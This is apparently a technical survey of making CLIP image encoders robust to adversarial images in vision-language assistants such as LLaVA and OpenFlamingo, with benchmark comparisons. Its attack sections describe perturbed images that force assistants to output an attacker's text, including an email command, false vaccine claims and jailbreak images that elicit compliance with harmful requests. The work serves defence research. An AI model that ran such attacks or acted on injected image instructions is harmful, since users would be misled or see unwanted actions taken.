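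## Putting a robust encoder into a vision-language assistant

An adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder takes the same images as the original and outputs vectors of the same size, so a developer can load it into an assistant built around CLIP without training anything else. The quality of the assistant's answers then depends largely on how closely the new vectors match the old ones.

### From image to answer

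LLaVA-1.5 7B has three parts: CLIP's ViT-L/14 vision encoder, a small projection network, and Vicuna, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a horse and asks for a caption.

1. The vision encoder divides the photograph into patches (256 of them at 224 by 224 pixels) and turns each one into a vector of 1,024 numbers. LLaVA takes these vectors from the encoder's second-last layer.
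2. The projection network converts each patch vector into one with 4,096 numbers, the size Vicuna uses for words.
3. Vicuna reads the converted patches along with the request and writes the caption one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

OpenFlamingo 9B combines the same kind of encoder with another language model, MPT-7B. Added cross-attention layers let the language model use the image vectors as it generates text.

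*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes LLaVA's two training stages. The first stage trains only the projection, on pairs of images and texts. The second trains the projection and the language model together to follow instructions. CLIP's weights stay frozen in both stages, so the projection and the language model have only been trained with CLIP's original vectors.

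If a new encoder produced the same vectors as the original for clean images, LLaVA would give the same answers. FARE is designed to keep these vectors the same, unlike TeCoA. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a connector unit computes 2a − b − 1 from an embedding (a, b), so doubling the length of (3, 4) triples the unit's output from 1 to 3. A change of direction can be just as disruptive. If the embedding moves to (3.4, 3.7), its length barely changes and CLIP still classifies the photograph as a dog, but the unit's output rises from 1 to 2.1. The language model then receives an input that had a different meaning during its training.

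FARE's loss uses only the class token from the end of the encoder, so it doesn't directly control the patch vectors that LLaVA takes as input. Those vectors could drift even if the class token didn't change. They probably don't drift far, because the class token gets its information from the patches and a short run with a low learning rate keeps all the weights close to CLIP's. But this isn't guaranteed, so tests are needed to justify swapping the encoders.

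### How to attack an assistant

For an image x, a request p and an answer y made up of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, the language model's loss is

L(x, p, y) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, p)

An untargeted attack changes the image to raise this loss for a correct answer, while a targeted attack changes it to lower the loss for a sentence the attacker has chosen. In both cases the attacker backpropagates through the language model, the projection and the encoder to the pixels.

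Raising the loss on one correct caption may not do much harm, because the assistant can switch to another correct caption. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore used several captions in their untargeted attacks:

1. Run APGD for 100 steps against each of the five captions that people wrote for the image, using half-precision arithmetic, which is fast but rounds the gradients more.
2. After each run, score the assistant's new caption. Stop attacking the image if the score is below 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k, the two captioning datasets.
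3. Attack the remaining images again in single precision, starting from the most damaging change found so far.

For questions, they attacked the five most common human answers and stopped once the assistant's score was zero. They then tried to force the answers "Maybe" and "Word", but only "Maybe" for TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures.

These extra steps matter most when testing a defended assistant. On 200 COCO images attacked at 4/255, OpenFlamingo with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 had a caption score of 55.6 under an earlier single attack, but 21.7 under the full procedure. With the original CLIP encoder, the scores were 2.9 and 1.1, so an attack that seems strong enough against the undefended model can still make the defence look much stronger than it is.

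### Caption and question scores

Schlarmann's team tested each encoder on COCO and Flickr30k captions and on two sets of questions, TextVQA and VQAv2. They changed nothing else in the assistants. The robust scores come from 500 images per dataset:

| Encoder and training radius | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
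| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

Each figure averages question-answering accuracy, in per cent, with CIDEr scores for captions, which measure how well a caption matches those written by people and can exceed 100. Captions therefore have more influence on the average.

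With both encoders trained at 4/255, FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is that LLaVA performs better on clean images, by 13.6 points on captions and 6.0 on questions. When LLaVA is attacked at 4/255, FARE's lead shrinks to 4.5 points on captions (31.9 to 27.4) and 0.2 on questions (20.7 to 20.5).

A robust encoder lowers accuracy more on reading text than on answering general questions. LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 keeps 92% of its clean accuracy on VQAv2 but only 74% on TextVQA. With TeCoA at the same radius, it keeps 85% on VQAv2 and 56% on TextVQA. A robust encoder may learn to ignore fine details such as small letters.

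A larger language model doesn't make up for the clean performance lost by switching to a robust encoder. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, the average clean score falls from 77.8 with CLIP to 72.4 with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 and 65.4 with the one trained at 4/255. The smaller LLaVA loses about as much.

For the smaller LLaVA, training FARE with a radius of 4/255 instead of 2/255 lowers the clean score by 6.1 points and raises the score under attack at 4/255 by 6.2. So the larger radius is better only if attackers alter about half or more of all images at that strength, or if some attacks do much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

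### Forcing an exact sentence

In a targeted attack, a stranger could post an altered photograph online that makes an assistant reply with the stranger's chosen words when a user asks about it. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on LLaVA, with 25 images each. The targets included a link to a website, advice to sell stocks, a false claim about vaccines, and a command to send an email. The email command could be dangerous if the assistant has access to an email program.

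| Encoder and training radius | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 0% | 3.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 0% | 2.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 0% | 0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 0% | 0% |

The attack used 10,000 steps. With only 500 steps, it succeeded against the original CLIP in 59.3% of cases at 2/255, so a shorter test would have made even the undefended assistant look partly robust. No successes in 150 attempts is strong evidence, though the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 2%.

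The protection also depends on the attack radius. Malik, Naseer and Khan ran the 10,000-step attack on 25 COCO images with three target captions each. At a radius of 8/255, targeted attacks again largely succeeded against the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

### When the forced sentence fails but the answer is wrong

Schlarmann's team counted an attack as successful only if the exact target sentence appeared in the output, so an assistant could still describe the picture wrongly when the attack was counted as a failure.

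In one example, LLaVA with the FARE encoder correctly described a person in a red jacket skiing down a hill. The attacker then altered the photograph to make LLaVA output "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing". LLaVA instead described a man standing in front of a computer screen. The attack failed by the official measure, but the description no longer mentioned a skier. A computer screen seems closer to stock markets than a ski slope is, so the attack may have moved the image part of the way towards its target.

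*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) measured caption quality during targeted attacks at 4/255. Against FARE trained at 2/255, only 3% of the attacks forced the target sentence, but the average caption score was 23.5. Against FARE trained at 4/255, none succeeded and the average score was 75.3. The two encoders would look almost equally good if compared only on attack success rate.

Untargeted attacks do more damage because they only need to make the answer wrong. In Schlarmann's tests, such an attack at 4/255 lowered the COCO caption score from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE trained at 4/255. In an example from *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, an attack at 2/255 made LLaVA with a FARE encoder describe a construction crane as "a giraffe standing in front of a building". A user could easily act on a fluent wrong answer like this, especially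 if they can't see the picture.

### Images made for another assistant

An attacker who lacks access to an assistant can try to fool it with images made using another assistant, if both use CLIP's public encoder. Schlarmann's team tested this with COCO images attacked at 4/255. Images made to fool OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, and images made to fool LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's to 8.3, even though the two assistants have different language models and connect them to the encoder differently.

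With the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA scored 115.9 and OpenFlamingo 78.0 on the same images, about as high as on clean images. Training at the larger radius gave slightly lower scores, 108.8 and 75.7, probably because this attack wasn't designed for either robust encoder, so clean performance mattered more.

These tests used only images made against the original CLIP. The FARE encoders are also public, so if many assistants adopted one, attackers could design images against it instead. They could then again attack several assistants at once through the shared encoder, although the attacks would be harder to make.

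### Missing objects and science questions

A less accurate encoder could also make an assistant describe things that aren't there. The POPE benchmark tests this by asking whether a particular object is in a picture. Its F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that get a "yes". On clean images, LLaVA's average was:

| Encoder and training radius | POPE, F1 score | Science questions, accuracy (%) |
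|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 84.5 | 64.5 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 76.3 | 62.3 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 75.9 | 61.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

Schlarmann and colleagues conclude from F1 scores that TeCoA makes LLaVA hallucinate much more than FARE does. However, the F1 score also falls when the assistant overlooks an object. In one of their examples, LLaVA with a TeCoA encoder failed to recognise a clearly visible crowd of people. The robust encoders make LLaVA worse at this task, but the F1 score alone doesn't show how often LLaVA invents objects.

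The science questions come with a picture and an explanation of the relevant concept. FARE at 2/255 loses only 1.1 points on them, and Schlarmann's team concludes that making the encoder robust with FARE doesn't harm reasoning. But the language model may be able to answer many of these questions mostly from the text, which would make the test less sensitive to the encoder. The bigger losses on TextVQA suggest that questions which depend on visual detail are a better test for damage.

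### Jailbreak images

Some attacks use an image to make an assistant comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Schlarmann and colleagues ran an existing attack of this kind against LLaVA with each of three encoders and counted how many of 40 harmful requests LLaVA complied with. They allowed the attack to make much larger changes to the image than in the other tests, with limits ranging from 16/255 to 64/255.

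With the original CLIP, compliance rose steadily as the attack radius grew. With the TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255, compliance stayed close to its no-attack level at radii up to 32/255. At 64/255 it rose, but less than with CLIP. The two robust encoders did about equally well.

The researchers call this evaluation preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, because attacks of this kind are still improving. A robust encoder also doesn't fix the language model's own weaknesses. Even without an attack, LLaVA complied with about a third of the requests whichever encoder it used. An attacker can also avoid the encoder by typing a manipulative request instead of altering an image.

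### Sim-CLIP

Hossain and Imteaj designed Sim-CLIP as an improvement on FARE. They argue that squared distances work poorly in spaces with many dimensions and that the angle between two embeddings captures meaning better. With φ for the encoder in training, x for the clean image and z for the attacked one, their loss is

L = −½[cos(φ(z), sg(φ(x))) + cos(φ(x), sg(φ(z)))]

Here sg, for stop-gradient, means treating a vector as a constant when calculating the update. Sim-CLIP fine-tunes ViT-L/14 for two epochs on ImageNet with ten-step PGD, much like FARE.

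Unlike FARE, Sim-CLIP has no frozen copy of the original encoder. Its loss only compares the clean and attacked embeddings with each other, so both could move away from CLIP's original embeddings. Cosine similarity also ignores the embeddings' length, which was one of the objections to TeCoA. In theory, Sim-CLIP should therefore be less suitable than FARE for swapping into an assistant.

Without a fixed target, the encoder could also collapse by giving every image the same vector. The stop-gradient is meant to prevent this, but it can't in the formula as written. The ordinary gradient of −cos(φ(z), φ(x)) has one part through φ(z) and another through φ(x). The first term of Sim-CLIP's loss gives half of one part, and the second gives half of the other. Their sum is exactly half the ordinary gradient, so the stop-gradient only halves the gradient, and the AdamW optimizer largely cancels that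 scaling. Similar methods for learning from unlabelled images usually pass one of the embeddings through an extra small network, so that the stop-gradient changes more than the gradient's size. Sim-CLIP's encoders evidently didn't collapse, perhaps because they started from CLIP and trained only briefly.

In Hossain and Imteaj's tests, Sim-CLIP beat FARE on most tasks in both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. The retests don't reproduce its lead on captions. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, tested the encoders with an ensemble of attacks like Schlarmann's, while Malik, Naseer and Khan's figures in this table come from a weaker attack that uses only one caption per image. These are COCO caption scores for LLaVA-1.5 7B, with the robust encoders trained at 4/255:

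| Tested by | CLIP, attacked at 4/255 | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked at 4/255 | Sim-CLIP, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 3.1 | 102.4 | 40.9 | Not tested |
| Hossain and Imteaj | 13.5 | 119.4 | 83.5 | 90.3 |
| *Robust-LLaVA* | 3.6 | 117.3 | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| Malik, Naseer and Khan | 12.9 | 108.7 | 67.2 | 60.7 |

FARE scores 35 to 41 when the attack reduces the original CLIP to about 3, and 67 to 84 when the attack leaves CLIP at about 13. Most of the differences between rows must come from the strength of the attack, so the scores of 83.5 and 90.3 are probably weak evidence of how well the encoders would withstand a strong attack.

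In *Robust-LLaVA*, Sim-CLIP did better than FARE on three sets of questions, averaging 25.1% under attack at 4/255 compared with 22.0%. But it scored lower on clean COCO captions, with 106.8 compared with FARE's 117.3. The two retests also share researchers, and several of their Sim-CLIP scores match to the second decimal, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Overall, Sim-CLIP looks roughly as good as FARE.

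### Adding captions to FARE's loss

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning* (DAFT) adds a caption term to FARE's squared distance. It asks the attacked image to match its own caption better than the closest wrong caption in the batch, by a margin of 0.2 in cosine similarity. The researchers fine-tuned every encoder on COCO at 4/255 and put it into LLaVA-1.5 7B. They then attacked 1,000 images from each of two captioning and four question datasets:

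| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 3.1 | 55.3 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0 | 21.3 |
| PMG-AFT | 66.1 | 20.0 | 42.5 | 20.9 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 23.6 |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 24.5 |

DAFT's gain over FARE under attack is small, and its clean scores are slightly lower. The choice of COCO probably contributes to the gain, because VQAv2 and OKVQA also use COCO photographs. At 4/255, DAFT leads FARE by 2.9 points on COCO captions, 1.5 on VQAv2 and 1.9 on OKVQA. On the other three datasets, it leads by 1.2 points on Flickr30k and 1.1 on VizWiz, and trails by 0.7 on TextVQA.

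The ablation supports the argument for keeping the original embedding. An encoder trained with the caption term alone classified 33.7% of attacked images correctly at 2/255, compared with 26.9% for TeCoA. But LLaVA answered only 24.2% of questions correctly under attack with this encoder, compared with 26.1% with TeCoA and 29.0% with FARE. Robust classification therefore doesn't reliably predict how well an encoder will work in an assistant.

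### Leaving the encoder alone

The alternative is to keep CLIP's ordinary encoder and train the rest of the assistant to resist attacks. Malik, Naseer and Khan tried this by training LLaVA's projection and language model on attacked images. The average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and both were still zero under the ensemble attack at 8/255. If an attack can move the image vectors almost anywhere, the language model has nothing reliable to learn from. The same training helped when the assistant already had a robustly pretrained encoder.

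Adding random noise to each image before LLaVA processes it raised the ordinary encoder's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of robust assistants, even when the attacker averaged gradients over many noisy copies. But the researchers say this protection doesn't extend to an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the system, so they recommend it only when the attacker doesn't know how the system processes the image.

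They explain the effect with their finding that noise moves the features of attacked images more than those of clean ones. Xing and colleagues had found the opposite for CLIP classification and used it to detect attacks. The experiments use different types of attack and measure the movement differently, so both findings may be right. But a detector built for a classifier could easily fail in an assistant.

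### Assistants that have changed their encoder

All these LLaVA and OpenFlamingo tests of FARE start from CLIP's original encoder, but some newer assistants use an encoder that was trained further along with the language model. A FARE encoder made from the original CLIP would be the wrong replacement in those assistants, because their projection is fitted to the altered encoder's vectors.

Schlarmann and colleagues propose running FARE after the assistant is finished, with the assistant's own encoder as both the starting point and the frozen copy. They expect this to take little extra computation but didn't test it.

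*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses a similar approach for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The attacker places a visible patch in the image instead of making small changes everywhere. Fine-tuning pulls the encoder's output for the patched image towards the original encoder's output for the clean one. Unlike FARE, this method needs a second term to keep the output for clean images close to the original, because a patch always covers part of the image. The fine-tuned encoder then goes back into the robot model without retraining the rest.

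The order of training may matter. Malik, Naseer and Khan took an assistant with an already robust encoder and trained it further on attacked images. The average caption score under the ensemble attack was 43.5 when they kept the encoder's weights fixed and 35.1 when they trained those weights too. A developer who wants to adapt the encoder to an assistant should therefore probably do so before making it robust.

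## Billion-parameter encoders: fine-tuning or robust pretraining

Most of the results so far come from ViT-B or ViT-L, which are small by current standards. CLIP-style vision encoders come in five common sizes:

| Vision encoder | Blocks | Numbers per token | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 12 | 768 | 0.09 billion |
| ViT-L | 24 | 1,024 | 0.30 billion |
| ViT-H | 32 | 1,280 | 0.63 billion |
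| ViT-g | 40 | 1,408 | 1.01 billion |
| ViT-bigG | 48 | 1,664 | 1.84 billion |

These counts follow from the encoders' dimensions, since a block with w numbers per token has between 12w² and 14w² weights. They exclude the text encoder. Only ViT-g and ViT-bigG reach a billion parameters, but ViT-H is still twice as large as the encoder in LLaVA.

One way to make encoders of this size robust is to fine-tune a larger pretrained model with a recipe such as FARE. The other is to train on attacked images from the start, which takes hundreds of times more computation than FARE but lets the encoder learn from a billion images instead of one million.

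### FARE on ViT-H and ViT-g

*Robustness in Both Domains* extends FARE to ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The researchers kept the ten-step attack and the radius of 2/255. To save compute, they halved the number of updates to 10,000 and, for ViT-g, the batch size to 64 images. ViT-H was therefore trained on each ImageNet image about once, and ViT-g on only half of the images.

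Counting passes the same way as for FARE gives 14 million for ViT-H and 7 million for ViT-g. The original OpenCLIP models were trained on 32 billion and 12 billion images, according to their names, so each run used about 0.05% as many passes as pretraining. Adjusted for encoder size, the ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g runs used fairly similar amounts of computation, equivalent to about 28, 29 and 24 million passes through ViT-L.

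| Encoder | ImageNet, clean before (%) | ImageNet, clean after (%) | ImageNet, 2/255 (%) | 13 unseen datasets, clean before (%) | Unseen, clean after (%) | Unseen, 2/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.4 | 74.7 | 47.6 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 41.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 48.4 | 77.9 | 70.9 | 45.9 |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 41.8 | 76.9 | 69.0 | 41.7 |

The unseen-dataset results after fine-tuning also use a fine-tuned text encoder, which lowers some scores by a point or two.

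Short fine-tuning still works at a billion parameters. All three original encoders scored 0.0% under attack, and ViT-g rose to about 42% after fine-tuning on half of ImageNet. But ViT-g did worse than ViT-H on every measure after fine-tuning, so the table doesn't show that larger encoders become more robust. The researchers think the gap may be due to ViT-g's smaller batches, but ViT-g was also trained on fewer images in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

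Most of ViT-H's lead over ViT-L on the unseen datasets comes from two of them. Under attack, ViT-H scored 55.6% on Stanford Cars and ViT-L scored 27.8%. On the tumour slides of PCAM, ViT-H scored 37.9% under attack and ViT-L scored 22.1%, though neither encoder is much better than chance there on clean images. Without these two datasets, ViT-H's lead shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.4.

The cars result probably has more to do with pretraining data than with size. The original ViT-H classified 92.2% of clean car images correctly, compared with 77.5% for the original ViT-L. OpenCLIP pretrained its ViT-H on about two billion image-text pairs, while OpenAI used 400 million for its ViT-L. FARE can only preserve what the original encoder recognises, so a better starting encoder should do better under attack. Separating the effect of data from that of size would require several encoders pretrained on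 the same data and fine-tuned with the same schedule, but these three differ in both data and schedule.

Embedding distances give a cleaner comparison. On 100 ImageNet images, the researchers measured how far attacks at 2/255 could move each encoder's embedding from the original one. FARE cut the average squared distance from 790 to 56 for ViT-L, from 1,043 to 90 for ViT-H and from 2,173 to 181 for ViT-g, leaving 7% to 9% of it in each case. Fine-tuning also moved the clean embeddings, by 4% to 5% of the original attack distance at every size. FARE therefore seems to preserve embeddings about equally well on all three encoders, even though the larger ones were fine-tuned on less data. The researchers suggest that larger encoders have larger distances because their embeddings have more dimensions, but ViT-H and ViT-g both use 1,024, so something else must explain the difference between those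 two.

### Robust text encoders

*Robustness in Both Domains* is mainly about CLIP's other half. An attacker may be able to change the text instead of the image, for example by adding a typing error to a search query. LEAF, the method in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applies FARE's idea to sentences. With ψ for the text encoder in training and ψ₀ for the frozen original, the loss on a sentence t is

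max over t′ of ‖ψ(t′) − ψ₀(t)‖²

where t′ differs from t by one character. There is no gradient to follow from one letter to another, so the attack searches at random:

1. Pick 50 positions in the sentence, put a space at each one in turn, and keep the position that raises the loss most.
2. Try 50 random characters at that position, and keep the most damaging one.

The search also rejects changes that create a new English word. Otherwise it could turn "bear" into "beer", and training would teach the encoder that the two words mean the same thing. Dropping this rule made ViT-L's text encoder slightly more robust but cut clean ImageNet accuracy from 72.6% to 65.5%. The class names had moved closer together in the embedding space.

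In the main test, models sort news stories into four topics by comparing each story with one picture per topic. When an attacker could change one character, LEAF raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.2% for ViT-L, from 37.5% to 53.3% for ViT-H and from 32.9% to 46.3% for ViT-g. All of these results use robust image encoders. Accuracy on unaltered stories changed by less than two points.

LEAF also covers the text encoder of ViT-bigG, which the image generator Stable Diffusion XL uses together with ViT-L's. With robust versions of both text encoders, images generated from captions with two altered characters matched the original captions better, scoring 27.1 instead of 24.7. Images generated from unaltered captions score about 32. ViT-bigG's image encoder still has no FARE result. The researchers trained the image and text encoders separately and didn't test an attacker who changes both inputs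 at once.

### AdvXL: weak attacks first, stronger ones at the end

Training a giant encoder on attacked images from the start sounds hopelessly expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, made it affordable with AdvXL, which uses tiny images and weak attacks for most of the training. The largest runs had three parts:

| Part | Image width (pixels) | Images processed | Attack steps | Passes |
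|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 84 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 15.4 billion |
| Fine-tuning | 224 | 38.4 million | 3 | 154 million |
| Final adjustment | 336 | 6.4 million | 3 | 26 million |

An 84-pixel image has 36 patches, compared with 256 at 224 pixels, so each pass takes about a seventh of the computation. The images come from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs from the web. AdvXL uses CLIP's contrastive loss to train the image encoder with a frozen, pretrained text encoder, and then fine-tunes the image encoder on ImageNet.

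Tests with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet alone showed that the weak first stage is good enough. The researchers trained the model for 200 epochs on 112-pixel images, then for a short second stage at full size. Final robust accuracy was between 52.5% and 52.6% whether the first stage used one, two or three attack steps. Without the second stage, it was 39.3%. Using full-size images throughout gave 54.5%, so the small images lowered robust accuracy by about 2 points but cut the first stage's computation by three quarters.

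ViT-B/16 didn't collapse during 200 epochs of training with one-step attacks at 4/255, even without a robust starting point. Also using one-step attacks in the second stage lowered the final score by only 1.9 points.

ViT-g/14 reached 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, where the previous record was 59.6%. It also reached 70.4% under an ℓ2 limit of 2 and 46.7% under an ℓ1 limit of 75, though its training included neither kind of attack. TeCoA's ViT-L/14, also trained at 4/255 with ImageNet's class names, reached 44.3% on ImageNet under the first two attacks of AutoAttack. None of these ImageNet scores is zero-shot, because both methods trained on ImageNet.

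Wang and colleagues put the compute for AdvXL's ViT-g at 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations. Their totals fit a count that multiplies, for each training image, the number of attack steps plus one by the operations needed to process the image. ViT-L/14 needs about 81 billion operations per image, so by the same count FARE's run takes 2.3 × 10¹⁸, about 1/280 of AdvXL's. The second and third parts of AdvXL alone make more than six times as many passes as FARE, through a larger encoder.

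But OpenAI's ordinary pretraining of ViT-L/14 comes to about 10²¹ by this count. A billion-parameter encoder can therefore be robustly pretrained with less computation than OpenAI used to pretrain a non-robust encoder a third of its size. The usual warning that attacks multiply the computation needed for pretraining is based on using full-size images throughout. Still, someone who already has CLIP needs only the computation for FARE, whereas AdvXL starts from scratch and takes thousands of GPU-days.

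### What size, data and training length each add

AdvXL's experiments come closest to separating these effects, because some pairs of runs differ in only one respect. The table gives the change in accuracy on ImageNet, with attacks at 4/255. The last row uses AutoAttack, and the others use 20-step PGD.

| Change | Clean (points) | Robust (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L, trained on ImageNet | +1.8 | +2.2 |
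| ViT-L to ViT-H, trained on ImageNet | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet to ImageNet-21K (13 million images), same training length | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| ViT-L on ImageNet-21K, first stage three times as long | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21K to 400 million web images, first stage another three times as long | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H, longer training on ImageNet-21K | +1.8 | +2.2 |
| ViT-H to ViT-g, trained on DataComp-1B | 0.0 | +1.2 |

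The ViT-H runs also differ from the ViT-L runs in patch size and attack steps, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. It's still fairly clear that larger encoders need more images before their size is useful, and that ImageNet's 1.28 million aren't enough for ViT-H. More data and longer training raised the same ViT-L's accuracy under attack from 54.7% to 62.2%, while going from ViT-B to ViT-H on ImageNet added only 2.4 points.

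The last row is the only direct test of passing a billion parameters with everything else fixed. It took 60% more compute and gained 1.2 points, or about 60 of the 5,000 test images. (The researchers' results table lists ViT-H/14 with 304 million parameters, which is ViT-L's count. Their compute total fits the correct figure of about 630 million.)

This suggests that running FARE on a bigger encoder won't add much robustness. If 200 epochs on ImageNet aren't enough to make use of ViT-H's capacity, one epoch probably isn't either. FARE may be less limited by this because it only has to stabilise features the encoder already has, but the ViT-H and ViT-g results don't suggest a large benefit from size either.

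### Double Visual Defense: robust CLIP from the start

AdvXL produces an ImageNet classifier. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) use a similar approach to train ΔCLIP, a robust CLIP that keeps its zero-shot abilities. They train ViT-H/14 on DataComp-1B in three stages, with two attack steps at 112 pixels, three at 224 and four at 336. Half the captions are the original web text and half come from a captioning model. They first train the text encoder on clean data, then freeze it. They also add a loss for generating the caption, which improved both clean and robust accuracy in early tests.

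The researchers compared ΔCLIP with TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255. The last two columns show averages over five ImageNet variants: new photographs, hard photographs, renditions, unusual viewpoints and sketches.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, 4/255 (%) | Variants, clean (%) | Variants, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 76.6 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 0.0 |
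| TeCoA, ViT-L/14 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 50.4 | 24.6 |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 53.3 | 21.4 |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 at 336 pixels | 74.8 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 50.6 |

ΔCLIP's robust accuracy on the variants is more than twice that of either fine-tuned encoder, and its clean accuracy is much higher. The attack seems about as strong as in earlier tests, since Schlarmann and colleagues measured 33.3% for the same FARE encoder on ImageNet.

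The table compares a ViT-H with two ViT-Ls, but the FARE version of ViT-H from *Robustness in Both Domains* largely rules out size as an explanation. On ImageNet, it scored 48.4% under attacks at 2/255, while ΔCLIP scored 60.0% at twice that radius. A larger radius can only make an attack stronger, so ΔCLIP must be at least 11.6 points ahead at 2/255, with only 2 points less clean accuracy. The two encoders have the same architecture, although ΔCLIP uses larger images and the FARE run was short. Robust pretraining on a huge dataset evidently adds robustness beyond what one pass over ImageNet provides.

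Some of that may come from training data that covers more subjects. Wang and colleagues report that ΔCLIP leads the fine-tuned encoders by about 70 points on Stanford Cars under attack, a much larger gap than on ImageNet. Changing the starting encoder had already doubled FARE's score on cars, so part of ΔCLIP's lead there probably comes from the web data, and applying FARE to an ordinary encoder trained on DataComp-1B would probably produce that part of the gain too.

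The claim that ΔCLIP gets its robustness at "little-to-no cost in clean data performance" is too generous. On ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs, ΔCLIP scored 46.1%, while the original CLIP at the same image size scored 77.5%. On ObjectNet, which has unusual viewpoints, the scores were 63.3% and 71.7%. ΔCLIP should have scored higher, because it has twice as many parameters and about three times as many training images. The right baseline is a ViT-H trained in the same way on unattacked images, and comparing ΔCLIP with it would probably show a larger loss.

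### Assistants built around robust encoders

AdvXL's encoders can't simply replace CLIP in LLaVA, because nothing in their training ties their output to CLIP's embeddings. For *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues first checked whether such encoders carry the right kind of information at all. They froze each robust encoder φᵣ and trained a single matrix W on ImageNet images to reduce

‖φ(x) − Wφᵣ(x)‖²

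where φ is the original CLIP encoder. They then used Wφᵣ(x) for zero-shot classification and attacked it at 1/255. A ViT-B and a ResNet-101 that had learned robustly from ImageNet alone fell below 60% on every dataset. AdvXL's ViT-H and ViT-g kept most of their robustness. The researchers emphasise the size of the models, but the training data differed just as much.

They went on to train LLaVA around the two large encoders, so that its language model could adapt to them. The table averages caption scores on COCO and Flickr30k with accuracy on TextVQA:

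| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 85.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| FARE, ViT-L | 72.9 | 33.5 | 21.1 | 11.4 |
| Sim-CLIP, ViT-L | 65.4 | 30.8 | 20.4 | 9.0 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H | 64.5 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 24.7 |
| AdvXL, ViT-g | 66.6 | 52.4 | 43.3 | 26.8 |

Under attacks at 4/255, the assistant with ViT-g scores twice as high as the one with FARE, and its score at 8/255 is still higher than the FARE assistant's at 4/255. On clean images, it scores 6.3 points lower than the FARE assistant. If all mistakes are equally bad, it is the better choice when attackers alter more than about 22% of the images at 4/255, which is a high share for most uses.

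Accuracy drops most on tasks that require reading text. On clean TextVQA images, the original CLIP scored 44.1%, FARE 33.4% and AdvXL's ViT-g 24.3%. AdvXL's encoders were trained almost entirely on 84-pixel images, in which most writing is illegible, and then on ImageNet, which rarely requires reading. Either stage could explain the low score, but robust pretraining doesn't have to be done this way.

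Replacing ViT-H with ViT-g added about 2 points on both clean and attacked images, so encoder size again explains little of the gap. Some of AdvXL's remaining advantage may come from how the assistants were trained rather than from pretraining. FARE's encoder went into a LLaVA trained to use the original CLIP, whereas AdvXL's assistants were trained to use its encoders. Retraining LLaVA to use a FARE encoder would show how much this training matters.

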